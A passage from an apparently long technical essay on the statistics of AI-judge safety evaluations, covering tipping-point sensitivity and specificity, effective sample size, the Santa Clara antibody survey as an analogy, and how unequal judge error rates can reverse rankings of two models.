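The judge wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate passed all 220. By the study's keyword count, 114 notes described problems with the cart or order confirmation. The judge's scoring scheme had no category for such problems, and 113 of the 114 notes ended up under brand voice. Counting the notes as flags would give a flagged rate of 57% instead of zero, so a tester should check which output a zero came from before calculating anything from it.

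A small human-labelled sample was more informative than the gate. Two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15, the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. Even if only those 8 count, the defect rate is 10%, with a 95% lower confidence limit of about 5%, so 80 labels are enough to reject a defect rate below 1% for these test conversations. The rate for real customers could be lower, because the test program was designed to favour difficult scenarios.

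The same labels suggest that many of the bug notes are false alarms. At least one annotator found a defect in 16 of the 80 conversations, or 20%. If the 220 conversations had the same defect rate and the judge wrote a note on every defective one, it must also have written notes on about 46% of the good ones. The annotators may have missed some defects, which would lower that figure. Still, a gate that rejected every conversation with a note would probably reject many good ones.

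### Patterns, conversations and turns

The study's other caveat is that it measured recall per pattern, but the correction needs a sensitivity in the same unit as the flagged rate. According to the study, that unit should be the turn, one exchange within a conversation. The gate's result is instead for whole conversations, of which it flagged 0 out of 100. The study's results table lists this figure under recall, but it is a flagged rate because some of the 100 conversations have no defects.

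Recall per pattern can differ widely from sensitivity per turn, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 bad turns fall into ten patterns, and a pattern counts as caught if the judge flags at least one of its turns. If each pattern covers 20 turns and the judge has a 1.1% chance of flagging any bad turn, it will catch about two of the ten patterns. Its recall per pattern is 0.2 and its sensitivity per turn is 0.011. Now suppose two common patterns cover 160 of the turns, and the judge flags every turn in those two and none in the other eight. Its recall per pattern is again 0.2, but its sensitivity per turn is 0.80.

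With 5,000 unflagged turns, the tipping sensitivity is 0.06. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 is far above that and the judge with 0.011 is far below it, so a reader can't tell from a pattern recall of 0.2 whether the conclusion holds.

The harm-rate limit must also be in the same unit. Suppose 1,000 conversations of seven turns produce no flagged conversations, and the limit is 1% of turns. If harmful turns occur at that limit and are scattered at random, about 6.8% of conversations contain at least one, and the tipping sensitivity per conversation is 0.04. If the harmful turns instead fill entire conversations, only 1% of conversations contain any, and the tipping sensitivity is 0.30. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 per conversation would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

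Companies have mixed units in published results. Kaur describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 model with 328 prompts and five responses to each. The model card reports that four prompts led to a harmful response. Those four prompts could have produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses out of 1,640, so the harm rate per response could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. Kaur recommends that testers report harmful events in the same unit as the sample size.

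Veterinary surveys have long faced this problem. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains how a country can argue that its cattle are free of a disease. Vets choose a "design prevalence", which corresponds to the harm-rate limit, and calculate how likely an all-negative survey would be if the disease were that common. They test individual animals but want to know about the herd or the whole territory. A positive antibody test may correctly show that a cow was once infected even though the herd no longer has infectious animals. The formulas in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* therefore use the test's sensitivity for the unit being surveyed.

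Even a sensitivity measured in the right unit may not carry over to longer conversations. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges that graded web agents. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest. These figures measure how often the judges recognized successes, not how often they caught failures, and Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis or claim that length alone caused the drop. The figures are still a good reason not to apply a rate from short conversations to long ones.

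### When turns are not independent

The rule of three assumes independent responses, but each turn in a conversation depends on the turns before it. An agent that makes an error may repeat it, and a judge that misses a problem once may miss it again for the same reason. As a result, 5,000 turns carry less information than 5,000 independent responses.

Kaur gives a standard correction that divides the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the 5,000 turns come from conversations of seven turns each, and flags within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is then 4, which reduces the effective sample size to 1,250. The tipping sensitivity rises from 0.06 to 0.24, so a judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 no longer supports the conclusion.

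Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the flagged rate vary between conversations. With the same correlation, that model gives a tipping sensitivity of about 0.16 and the judge would pass after all, so the choice of correction can decide a result this close.

For turns in sequence, Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, uses

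effective n = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

where ρ is now the correlation between one turn and the next. Schessl measured properties of the text in 202 conversations with 11,639 pairs of turns. For running totals, which change little from turn to turn, ρ was 0.928 and the effective sample size was only about 435. For a measure of how much the text changed between turns, it was 10,394. If a judge's flags were as persistent as the running totals, the tipping sensitivity for 11,639 unflagged turns would be about 0.69 instead of 0.03. This is also a rough figure, since the formula assumes that the dependence fades in a regular way.

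When the judge flags nothing, a tester can't estimate either correlation from its output. The cautious choice is to treat each conversation as a single observation. The 5,000 turns then count as about 714 observations, and the tipping sensitivity is 0.42.

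## The Santa Clara antibody survey and positives that may all be false

A claim that harm is present fails if false positives can account for every flag. In April 2020, statisticians and epidemiologists publicly debated a similar claim, based on a survey of COVID-19 antibodies, which are a sign of past infection, in Santa Clara County, California. The blood test corresponds to the judge, a positive result to a flag, and the prevalence (the share of people with antibodies) to the harm rate.

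For *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020) recruited volunteers through Facebook advertisements and tested 3,330 of them. Fifty tests (1.5%) were positive. The team reweighted the sample to match the county by sex, ethnicity and zip code, which raised the rate to 2.81%. They then corrected for the test's errors and got prevalence estimates from 2.49% to 4.16%, depending on which error rates they used. These estimates implied 48,000 to 81,000 infections, 50 to 85 times the 956 confirmed cases.

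If so many people had been infected, the virus was much less deadly than it looked. The team estimated that 0.12% to 0.2% of infected people die. Earlier estimates from areas with outbreaks were 0.5% to 1%, according to *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020).

### Fifty positives and 401 known negatives

The team estimated specificity from 401 blood samples that they assumed were free of the antibodies. The manufacturer tested 371 of them and got two false positives, and a Stanford laboratory tested the other 30 and got none. Together, these results give a specificity of 99.5%, with a 95% interval from 98.3% to 99.9%.

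At 99.5%, the survey should have produced about 17 false positives, leaving 33 real ones. At 98.5%, it should have produced about 50. Setting the prevalence to zero in the misclassification equation leaves p = 1 − Sp, so the tipping specificity is

Sp* = 1 − p = 98.5%

Sensitivity doesn't affect the tipping point because, if nobody has antibodies, there are none for the test to miss. The tipping point lay inside the team's own interval. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, made this objection in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford study finds COVID-19 cases were undercounted 50- to 85-fold* (2020). He said the county's true prevalence was obviously not zero, but "the data are consistent with zero."

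A direct comparison gives the same conclusion. If every positive were false, the volunteers and the known negatives would test positive at the same rate, and the 52 positives would be split between the two groups by chance. The known negatives would then have two or fewer of the positives about 7% of the time. This is some evidence of real infections, but it falls short of the usual 5% standard. The manufacturer's count later turned out to be three false positives instead of two, which raises the 7% to 16%.

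Bendavid and colleagues had published their own tipping point, but it was too low to test whether any of the positives were real. They wrote that if specificity was below 97.9%, the estimate would fall from 2.8% to less than 1% and its lower limit would include zero. The conclusion looked safe because 97.9% lies outside the interval for specificity. However, that value makes sense only as a tipping point for the reweighted rate of 2.81%. The reweighted rate is higher than the raw rate because the positives happened to fall in groups that the weights count more heavily, and it would still be 2.81% if all 50 positives were false. The tipping point for the claim that at least some positives are real has to come from the raw count, since a specificity of 97.9% would have produced about 70 false positives, more than the survey's total.

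### An interval that was too narrow

Using both sets of known negatives, the published interval for the prevalence ran from 2.01% to 3.49%, about 0.74 percentage points either side of the estimate. By the standard variance formula, uncertainty about specificity alone contributes about 0.8 points either side. Jeffrey Spence, a genetics researcher, told The Stanford Daily that the team seemed to have divided the variance by the number of people in the study, a step that doesn't belong in the calculation. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed that this was an error.

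The paper's text contains a smaller error. It gives the combined sensitivity as 80.3%, but the counts add up to 103 of 122, or 84.4%. The published estimate of 2.75% fits 84.4%, so the error probably didn't affect the result.

Gelman and Carpenter redid the calculation without the reweighting. Their model gives prevalence, sensitivity and specificity uniform priors and fits all three jointly to the survey and validation counts. The 95% interval for prevalence was 0% to 1.8%. Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, reran the model and got practically the same interval, 0.09% to 1.8%. The lower limit stays close to zero even with the reweighting. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) treated the reweighted rate as 94 real positive tests, an assumption that favors the survey, and still got an interval from 0.09%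 to 3.51%.

### Thirteen sets of known negatives

The team responded by collecting more validation data. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) describes how the team could not tell true positives from false ones while specificity was so poorly known. The revised study, dated 27 April, had 3,324 known negatives, 16 of which tested positive. The specificity estimate was still 99.5%, but its interval had narrowed to 99.2% to 99.7% in Gelman's reanalysis, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020). If specificity were 99.2%, about 27 of the 50 positives would be false.

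If the test has the same specificity everywhere, the new data show that many of the positives were real. The revised prevalence estimate without reweighting was 1.2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 1.8%.

The 3,324 samples came from 13 separate sets, however, and the sets don't look alike:

| Sets of known negatives | Samples | False positives | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven sets without a false positive | 2,412 | 0 | 0% |
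| The manufacturer's 371 and a set of 200 | 571 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Four sets of 31, 52, 108 and 150 | 341 | 11 | 3.2% |
| All 13 | 3,324 | 16 | 0.5% |

If the false-positive rate were a constant 0.5%, the largest set, with 1,102 samples, would be expected to contain about five false positives, but it had none. The last four sets together would be expected to contain one or two, but they had 11. Picking the worst sets after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but Gelman and Carpenter report that Fithian tested all the sets and found them incompatible with a constant specificity.

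Some of the difference may come from the reference standard. The team pointed out that three of the 13 sets, including those of 52 and 150 samples, contained blood drawn after the epidemic began, so a few of the "false" positives may have been undiagnosed infections. That can't explain the five false positives among the 139 samples in the sets of 31 and 108.

The survey's specificity can't have been as low as in the four worst sets, since a false-positive rate of 3.2% would have produced about 107 positives, not 50. But a specificity of 98.5% would be low enough for all 50 to be false, and the specificities of individual sets ranged from 94% to 100%. The survey also used whole blood from capillary draws, while the manufacturer had tested serum, the fluid left after blood clots. The high average over the 13 sets is reassuring about the survey only to the extent that the sets resemble one another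 and the survey resembles them.

Gelman and Carpenter therefore fitted a hierarchical model. It gives each set its own specificity, drawn from a common distribution whose spread the model estimates from the data. The survey gets its own draw from the same distribution, and sensitivity works in the same way. The results depend heavily on what one assumes about the spread:

| Known negatives | Assumption about the error rates | 95% interval for prevalence |
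|---|---|---|
| 401 | Same in every set | 0% to 1.8% |
| 3,324 | Same in every set | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| 3,324 | Vary between sets, weak prior on the spread | 0% to 16% |
| 3,324 | Vary between sets, stronger prior on the spread | 0.1% to 2.1% |

The second row is from Gelman's earlier analysis and the others are from his paper with Carpenter. The upper limit of 16% looks absurd for a survey in which 1.5% of people tested positive. It arises because only three validation sets measured sensitivity, so a weak prior leaves open the possibility that the test missed nearly every infection. The stronger prior excludes this possibility by assuming that error rates don't vary much between laboratories, which Gelman and Carpenter consider reasonable. The lower limit changes much less, as long as the prior allows specificity to vary somewhat.

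The added data established that the test is usually specific enough. For all the positives to be false, the survey's specificity would have to be about one percentage point below the average. Nobody measured that specificity by testing known negatives under the survey's own conditions. Gelman and Carpenter conclude that the numbers are consistent with both the team's claims and a near-zero infection rate, and that choosing between them requires outside knowledge.

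The county's 956 confirmed cases, about 0.05% of its population, already showed that infections were present. The survey was meant to show how many more there were, and it did this poorly. An infection rate of 0.1% would mean about twice as many infections as confirmed cases, and a rate of 2.1% would mean about 42 times as many. Even 42 is below the 50 in the headline, so the headline figure also depended on the reweighting, which critics disputed separately, along with the recruitment of volunteers.

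### A judge that flags one response in a thousand

Suppose an AI judge flags 0.1% of a model's responses, and a tester concludes that the model produces some harmful text. The tipping specificity is 99.9%. Validation data showing that specificity is "above 99%" add nothing, because the flagged rate is already an upper limit on the false-positive rate. The tester has to show how far the false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

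By the rule of three, this takes about 3,000 harmless responses, labelled by people, on which the judge doesn't raise one false alarm. If false alarms do occur, the tester needs more labels to keep the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate at 0.1%:

| False alarms in the labelled set | Harmless responses needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

These figures apply when the flagged rate is known exactly. If that rate is estimated from 10 flags in 10,000 responses, the first of them rises to about 3,500 under the direct comparison used above for the blood tests.

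A good judge can easily fail this check. If its actual false-positive rate is 0.05%, so that about half of its flags are real, it has only about a 22% chance of judging 3,000 harmless responses without a false alarm. The tester would need about 20,000 labels to have roughly an 80% chance of showing that the judge's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

Human labeling mistakes also start to matter at this scale. If annotators label one harmful response as harmless and the judge flags it, the tester counts a correct flag as a false alarm. The same error may have happened with the blood samples taken after the epidemic began. Someone should reread every apparent false alarm before counting it.

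The variation between the 13 sets suggests that a judge's measured false-alarm rate can depend on which responses are labelled. If 5% of the model's responses are harmless crime fiction and the judge wrongly flags 2% of those, that alone produces a flagged rate of 0.1%. A validation set of 3,000 harmless responses with no fiction could produce no false alarms, and the tester would wrongly conclude that harm is present. The labelled responses need to come from the same traffic as the flags, or at least cover the same kinds of text in similar proportions.

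Gelman and Carpenter suggest that future surveys could retest the positives. The equivalent for an AI judge is to have people read the flagged responses, which usually takes far less work than validating the judge's specificity. A judge that flags 0.1% of 100,000 responses leaves 100 to read. If readers confirm that even one is harmful, then harm is present, whatever the judge's specificity. If they read 30 flags chosen at random and none is harmful, probably fewer than 10% of the flags are real. When privacy rules prevent anyone from reading users' conversations, the tester must rely on labelled responses from elsewhere, which may differ from the private ones in the ways that cause false alarms.

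## Two models ranked by the same judge

In an invented example, an AI judge reads 10,000 responses from each of two models. It flags 200 responses from model A (2%) and 300 from model B (3%), and the tester reports that A is safer. Nobody has measured the judge's error rates. The ranking could still be wrong, but unless the judge does worse than chance, its error rates would have to differ between the two models.

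### Why shared errors keep the order

Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate on both models. The misclassification equation then gives

p_A = f + (Se − f)·π_A

p_B = f + (Se − f)·π_B

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the lone f, and what remains is

p_B − p_A = (Se − f)(π_B − π_A) = (Se + Sp − 1)(π_B − π_A)

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is Youden's J, which is positive for any judge better than chance, so the model with more flags is the more harmful one, apart from sampling error. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation and describes the judge as a "linear filter" because it multiplies every true difference by the same number.

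A poor judge can therefore still show correctly that B is the worse model. With Se = 0.90 and f = 0.5%, J is 0.895, and the observed gap of one percentage point corresponds to a true gap of 1.12 points. With Se = 0.30 and the same f, the true gap is 3.4 points, still with B worse.

A judge that is worse than chance (negative J) would reverse the order of the two models even if it treated them the same way. This is easy to rule out here because each model's flagged rate must lie between Se and f, so such a judge would have to flag less than 2% of harmful responses and more than 3% of harmless ones.

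When the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models, the flagged rates rank the models correctly but can misstate the ratio of their harm rates. If every flag is correct, B's harm rate is 1.5 times A's. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses from both models, about one percentage point of each flagged rate is false, and B's harm rate is about twice A's. The tester can say that A is safer, but needs to know f to say that B is 50% worse.

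Chance can also produce the wrong order, and a better judge reduces that risk. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 comparisons in which a tester picks one of three judges to rank five models. A tester who picked by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, chose the best judge for ranking 75% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy. Each simulated judge had the same pair of error rates for all five models, so the simulation doesn't cover judges whose error rates differ between models.

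### How different the errors would have to be

In *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, VanderWeele and Li (2018) define differential error for medical studies, where an exposure such as a drug might affect how researchers record an outcome. Here the "exposure" is which model wrote the response. The judge's error is differential if knowing the model helps predict the judge's label even when we already know whether the response is harmful.

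If the judge raises no false alarms, the harm rates are 0.02/Se_A and 0.03/Se_B, which are equal when Se_A is two-thirds of Se_B. If the judge catches 90% of B's harmful responses, the tipping point for A is 60%, where both models have a harm rate of 3.3%. Below 60%, A is the more harmful model. Se_B can't exceed 1, so the tipping point for A can't exceed 67%. A tester who shows that the judge catches more than 67% of A's harmful responses has therefore ruled out a reversal of the ranking caused by missed harmful responses.

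Now suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both models and its false-positive rate for A is 0.5%. A's corrected harm rate is then 1.68%. B's corrected rate falls to the same value when the judge's false-positive rate for B reaches 1.52%. A difference of about one percentage point in false-positive rates is therefore enough to reverse the ranking, whereas sensitivity had to differ by 30 points.

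The reason is visible if both models are given the same harm rate π and the two misclassification equations are subtracted again, this time with separate error rates:

p_B − p_A = π(Se_B − Se_A) + (1 − π)(f_B − f_A)

At harm rates between 1.7% and 3.3%, a one-point difference in the false-positive rate f moves the gap about 30 to 60 times as much as a one-point difference in sensitivity, because sensitivity affects only the harmful responses and f affects all the others.

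The worst case for "A is safer" is a judge with no false alarms on A and many on B. Setting f to zero for both models, the worst case for a harm-rate limit, therefore doesn't work for a ranking. With f_A = 0 and a sensitivity of 0.90 on both models, the ranking no longer holds once f_B reaches 1.02%.

These tipping points use the estimated ratio of flagged rates and don't allow for sampling error. If the responses are independent, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.26 to 1.79. At 1.26, if the judge raises no false alarms, the tipping sensitivity for A is 0.72 instead of 0.60. If both models answered the same prompts, the tester should keep each pair of answers together when resampling, as Fiedler recommends for model comparisons.

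### Four unknowns on a flat plot

A ranking has four bias parameters (Se_A, Se_B, f_A and f_B), but a contour plot has only two axes, so an analyst has to fix two of the parameters to plot the other two.

A useful plot puts Se_B on the horizontal axis and Se_A on the vertical axis. With no false alarms, the tipping line runs from the origin with a slope of two-thirds, and A is safer everywhere above it. If f is 0.5% for both models, the line drops, passing through Se_A = 0.54 instead of 0.60 at Se_B = 0.90. It drops because removing the same number of false flags from both models makes the remaining difference proportionally larger.

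The other plot has f_A on the horizontal axis and f_B on the vertical axis, with one shared sensitivity. The tipping line is again straight. At a sensitivity of 0.90, it runs from f_B = 1.02% on the left edge to f_A = 2% and f_B = 3%, where every flag is false. It stays about one percentage point above the diagonal f_A = f_B. The shared sensitivity hardly matters. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.50 moves the tipping value of f_B at f_A = 0.5% from 1.52% to 1.53%, so readers can use this plot without knowing the judge's sensitivity, provided they accept that it is the same for both models.

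If they don't accept that, the two plots can mislead, because small differences in both kinds of error add up. The table keeps Se_B at 0.90 and f_A at 0.5%:

| Sensitivity for A | False-positive rate for B at which the order tips | Difference from A's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.52% | 1.02 points |
| 0.75 | 1.21% | 0.71 points |
| 0.60 | 0.75% | 0.25 points |
| 0.54 | 0.50% | none |

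Suppose a judge's sensitivity is 0.75 for one model and 0.90 for the other. If its false-positive rates are equal, the models keep their order, but if those rates are 0.5% and 1.21%, the models tie. The same difference in false-positive rates leaves the order intact if the sensitivities are equal. An analyst can draw the false-positive plot once for each pair of sensitivities, but a reader then has to keep several plots in mind. VanderWeele and Li object that when a method varies all four rates separately, so many combinations remove the observed difference that the result is hard to interpret.

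### A threshold for the ratio of error rates

VanderWeele and Li replace the four rates with two ratios. In the terms used here, their result is that if two models have the same true harm rate but B's flagged rate is 1.5 times A's, then at least one of these must hold:

- Se_B/Se_A is at least 1.5.
- f_B/f_A is at least 1.5.

The proof for a tie is short. Let π be the shared harm rate. The ratio of flagged rates is

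p_B/p_A = [π·Se_B + (1 − π)·f_B] / [π·Se_A + (1 − π)·f_A]

Rearranging gives

p_B/p_A = w·(Se_B/Se_A) + (1 − w)·(f_B/f_A), where w = π·Se_A/p_A

The weight w is the share of A's flags that are correct, in other words the judge's precision on A. It lies between 0 and 1, so the observed ratio is a weighted average of the two error ratios. An average can't be larger than both of the numbers being averaged. If the observed ratio is 1.5, at least one of the error ratios must be 1.5 or more. (If the judge raises no false alarms on either model, only the sensitivity ratio remains.)

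The same condition must hold for A to be truly worse than B, as long as the judge does better than chance on B. Raising B's harm rate to A's level would then give B even more flags, so the weighted average would have to exceed 1.5.

The result also limits how much of a difference judge error can explain. If neither error ratio is above 1.2, then B received at most 1.2 times the flags it would have received under A's error rates. The rest must come from harm, so B's true harm rate is at least 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 times A's. This again assumes that the judge does better than chance.

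Meeting the condition is not enough to overturn the ranking. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both models and its false-positive rates are 0.5% for A and 0.75% for B. The ratio of false-positive rates is exactly 1.5, but the corrected harm rates are 1.68% and 2.52%, so A is still clearly safer. For the models to tie at 1.68%, the ratio of false-positive rates would have to be about 3, because about 75% of A's flags would be correct and the ratio would have a weight of only 25% in the average.

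A sensitivity ratio of 1.5 is also too small to produce a tie if there are false alarms. With sensitivities of 0.60 and 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.5% on both models, the harm rates are 2.52% and 2.79%. A tie is guaranteed whatever the weights only when the sensitivity ratio and the false-positive ratio are both 1.5, as in the third row of the table.

The theorem is therefore most useful for defending a ranking. Readers who believe both ratios are below 1.5 can accept that A is safer without estimating any of the four rates, but those who think one ratio might be higher need the full calculation.

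The threshold is only as high as the observed ratio, whereas the E-value, a similar threshold for unmeasured confounding, is always larger than the ratio to be explained. The threshold for a confidence limit is lower still. VanderWeele and Li discuss a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, in which women with low social support during pregnancy had 1.51 times the odds of depression (95% interval 1.03 to 2.22). Depression may itself have changed how the women described their support. Using a version of the theorem for errors in the exposure, which needs some extra conditions, VanderWeele and Li calculate that this effect would have to be at least 1.51-fold to explain away the estimate, but only 1.03-fold to make the interval include no association. In the example of the two models, the corresponding thresholds are 1.5 and 1.26.

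### When a ratio misleads

Good judges often have false-positive rates close to zero, and ratios of tiny numbers are hard to read. The next table gives the tipping point for B's false-positive rate at a shared sensitivity of 0.90:

| False-positive rate for A | Tipping rate for B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.03% | 1.02 points | 103 |
| 0.1% | 1.12% | 1.02 points | 11 |
| 0.5% | 1.52% | 1.02 points | 3.0 |
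| 1.0% | 2.01% | 1.01 points | 2.0 |
| 1.9% | 2.90% | 1.00 points | 1.5 |

The difference between the two false-positive rates stays at about one percentage point in every row, while their ratio falls from 103 to 1.5. A tester who reported that the rates "would have to differ by a factor of 11" would make the ranking sound very secure. But those rates are 0.1% for A and 1.12% for B, so the judge would still be right about almost 99% of B's harmless responses.

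A large ratio can also cause needless concern. False-positive rates of 0.01% and 0.1% differ by a factor of ten, well past the theorem's threshold of 1.5, but the difference adds only 0.09 percentage points to a gap of one point. For false positives, testers should therefore report the tipping difference next to the ratio. The ratio works well for sensitivity, because a judge with sensitivities of 0.60 and 0.90 on the two models distorts the comparison as much as a judge with 0.40 and 0.60, provided there are no false positives.

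Ratios are even less reliable when samples are small. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports three false positives among 32 negative responses under one prompt and one among 20 under another. The ratio of these rates is 1.9, but a standard test gives no evidence that the rates differ.

### How easily errors become unequal

Epidemiologists have long relied on a rule of thumb that equal error rates in two groups make the groups look more alike, so an observed difference is, if anything, too small. In *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) warn that equal error rates alone don't guarantee this. They also warn that bias describes the average result, so a single study can err in the other direction.

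*How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) shows by example that the rule's guarantee disappears if the error rates are only approximately equal. The paper advises against assuming exact equality unless it follows logically from the facts. For an AI judge it rarely follows, because two models seldom write the same responses.

The judge's false-positive rates on the two models must be closer to equal when the gap between their flagged rates is smaller. In the two-model example, the false-positive rates can differ by almost a full percentage point without overturning the ranking. If the flagged rates were 2.0% and 2.1%, a difference of about 0.1 points would be enough to overturn it, and few testers could rule that out.

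Johnson, Flanders and colleagues, in *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions*, show how a judge can reverse the order of two groups by being more accurate on one of them. They simulated a population in which 12.5% of patients and 10% of healthy people had been exposed to something, a true odds ratio of 1.29. The exposure records had a sensitivity and specificity of 95% for patients and 90% for healthy people. The expected recorded exposure is then 16.25% for patients and 18% for healthy people, and the observed odds ratio was 0.88. Patients seemed to have less exposure, although they had more, because their more accurate records contained fewer false positives. A judge that reads one model's responses more accurately could make that model look safer in the same way.

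Johnson and colleagues add that error rates are rarely exactly equal, because chance alone will make them differ a little. They also note that merging categories can create differential error even when the original measurements treat both groups alike. AI judges merge categories whenever they sort harm of many kinds and degrees into "harmful" and "harmless".

Suppose a judge catches 50% of mildly harmful responses and 95% of severely harmful ones, whichever model wrote them, and raises no false alarms. If 90% of A's harmful responses are mild, the judge's sensitivity for A is 54.5%. If only 10% of B's are mild, its sensitivity for B is 90.5%. The ratio of A's sensitivity to B's is 0.60, below the tipping point of two-thirds, so the flagged rates of 2% for A and 3% for B would correspond to harm rates of 3.7% and 3.3%. Hiding the models' names would not help, because the judge's detection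 rates at each severity are already the same for both models. Whether A is the worse model depends on how much mild harm should count, which a single harm rate can't determine.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions* (2026) found, in tests with planted clinical errors, that judges seemed to favour AI agents from their own model family, but the tendency disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of error. The reason the judge's error rates differ between two models doesn't matter for the ranking, but it does matter for the remedy. VanderWeele and Li's definition allows for measured characteristics, so judge error that differs between the models overall may be equal within each type of harm. If so, a tester could compare the models one type at a time.

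Crayton's study measures differential error directly, although it compares prompts instead of models. Six models answered 180 questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, under six kinds of prompt, and an automatic scorer labelled each response according to whether it made an unsupported claim. The scorer's overall F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) was high, at 0.916, but its false-positive rate was 1 in 38 under one prompt and 7 in 21 under another.

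On 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. None of the three comparisons that Crayton checked changed direction. The evidence is limited because another AI model supplied the reference labels and an overall test did not reject equal false-positive rates across the six prompts (p = 0.11). The scorer's 7-point overstatement of the increase is better supported, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8 points. Response style can also change a judge's errors, which gives testers another reason to measure those errors separately for each model.

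### One calibration set for several models

Many testers would try to solve the problem by correcting the flagged rates. Labelling responses from every model is expensive, so it is tempting to measure the judge's errors on one model and reuse them for the others. Fiedler shows why this can't rescue a ranking. If the same estimates of Se and f go into both corrections, f cancels and the corrected gap is

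(p_B − p_A)/J

The corrected gap is the raw gap divided by a positive number less than one. The correction therefore makes the gap larger without changing its direction, so if the raw scores rank the two models in the wrong order, the corrected scores do too, and by a wider margin.

Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice questions answered by two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, graded each model's reasoning, without the final answer, on whether it was good enough to reach the correct one. In the terms used here, a wrong answer corresponds to a harmful response and a failing grade to a flag.

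In biology, Gemma gave fewer wrong answers than Qwen (23.4% against 28.2%). The judge reversed this order, failing 30.1% of Gemma's answers and 17.4% of Qwen's. The main cause was false positives, as the judge failed about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's. Some of these false positives may not be judging mistakes in the usual sense, because a model can choose the right letter after poor reasoning, and the reference standard was based only on the letter.

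Fiedler then corrected both models with error rates measured on Qwen alone. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, so a positive number favours Gemma:

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw judge | Corrected with Qwen's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
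| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |

All eight estimates in the last two columns have the wrong sign, and none of their 95% intervals includes zero. The corrected figures are further from the truth than the raw ones in every row. In a simulation by Johnson and colleagues, a correction that wrongly assumed equal error rates also moved the odds ratio further from the true value of 1.29, from 0.88 to about 0.84.

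Fiedler proposes comparing J between the models as a warning sign. This would have given a warning in biology, where J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, but in mathematics the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. Fiedler says that such an interval is necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration set. For example, Mistral Large failed 11.3% of Gemma's correct mathematics answers and 5.3% of Qwen's, and the interval for that difference excluded zero.

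Suppose models A and B both have a harm rate of 1.68%, and the judge has Se = 0.90 and f = 0.5% on A, and Se = 0.91 and f = 1.5% on B. J is 0.895 for both, yet the whole gap in flagged rates comes from judge error. A tester who reused A's error rates for B would report a harm rate of 2.8% for B. Testers should compare sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately, because a rise in one can offset a rise in the other in J.

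Separate calibration sets remove the assumption of shared errors, but they don't help much if the judge is very weak. For biology with Mistral Large, Fiedler's correction with separate error rates gave a difference of −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to +53. Prediction-powered inference did better, giving +14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. It used the same total number of human labels as the shared correction, split between the two models. It ranked the models correctly, but its estimate was about three times too large and its interval excluded the true difference.

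In the two-model example, a tester would need about 1,550 harmless responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 0.5% and 1.5%. Detecting a difference between sensitivities of 0.60 and 0.90 takes only about 32 harmful responses from each. But at a harm rate of 3.3%, people would have to read nearly 1,000 random responses per model to find 32 harmful ones.

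The 500 flagged responses take less reading, and once people have read them all, false positives no longer matter. If readers confirm 150 of A's 200 flags and 250 of B's 300, the ranking reverses only if the judge's sensitivity for A is below 60% of its sensitivity for B. If they confirm 150 for each model, the counts are equal, and even a slightly lower sensitivity for A would make A the worse model.

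## Published safety rankings tested against judge error

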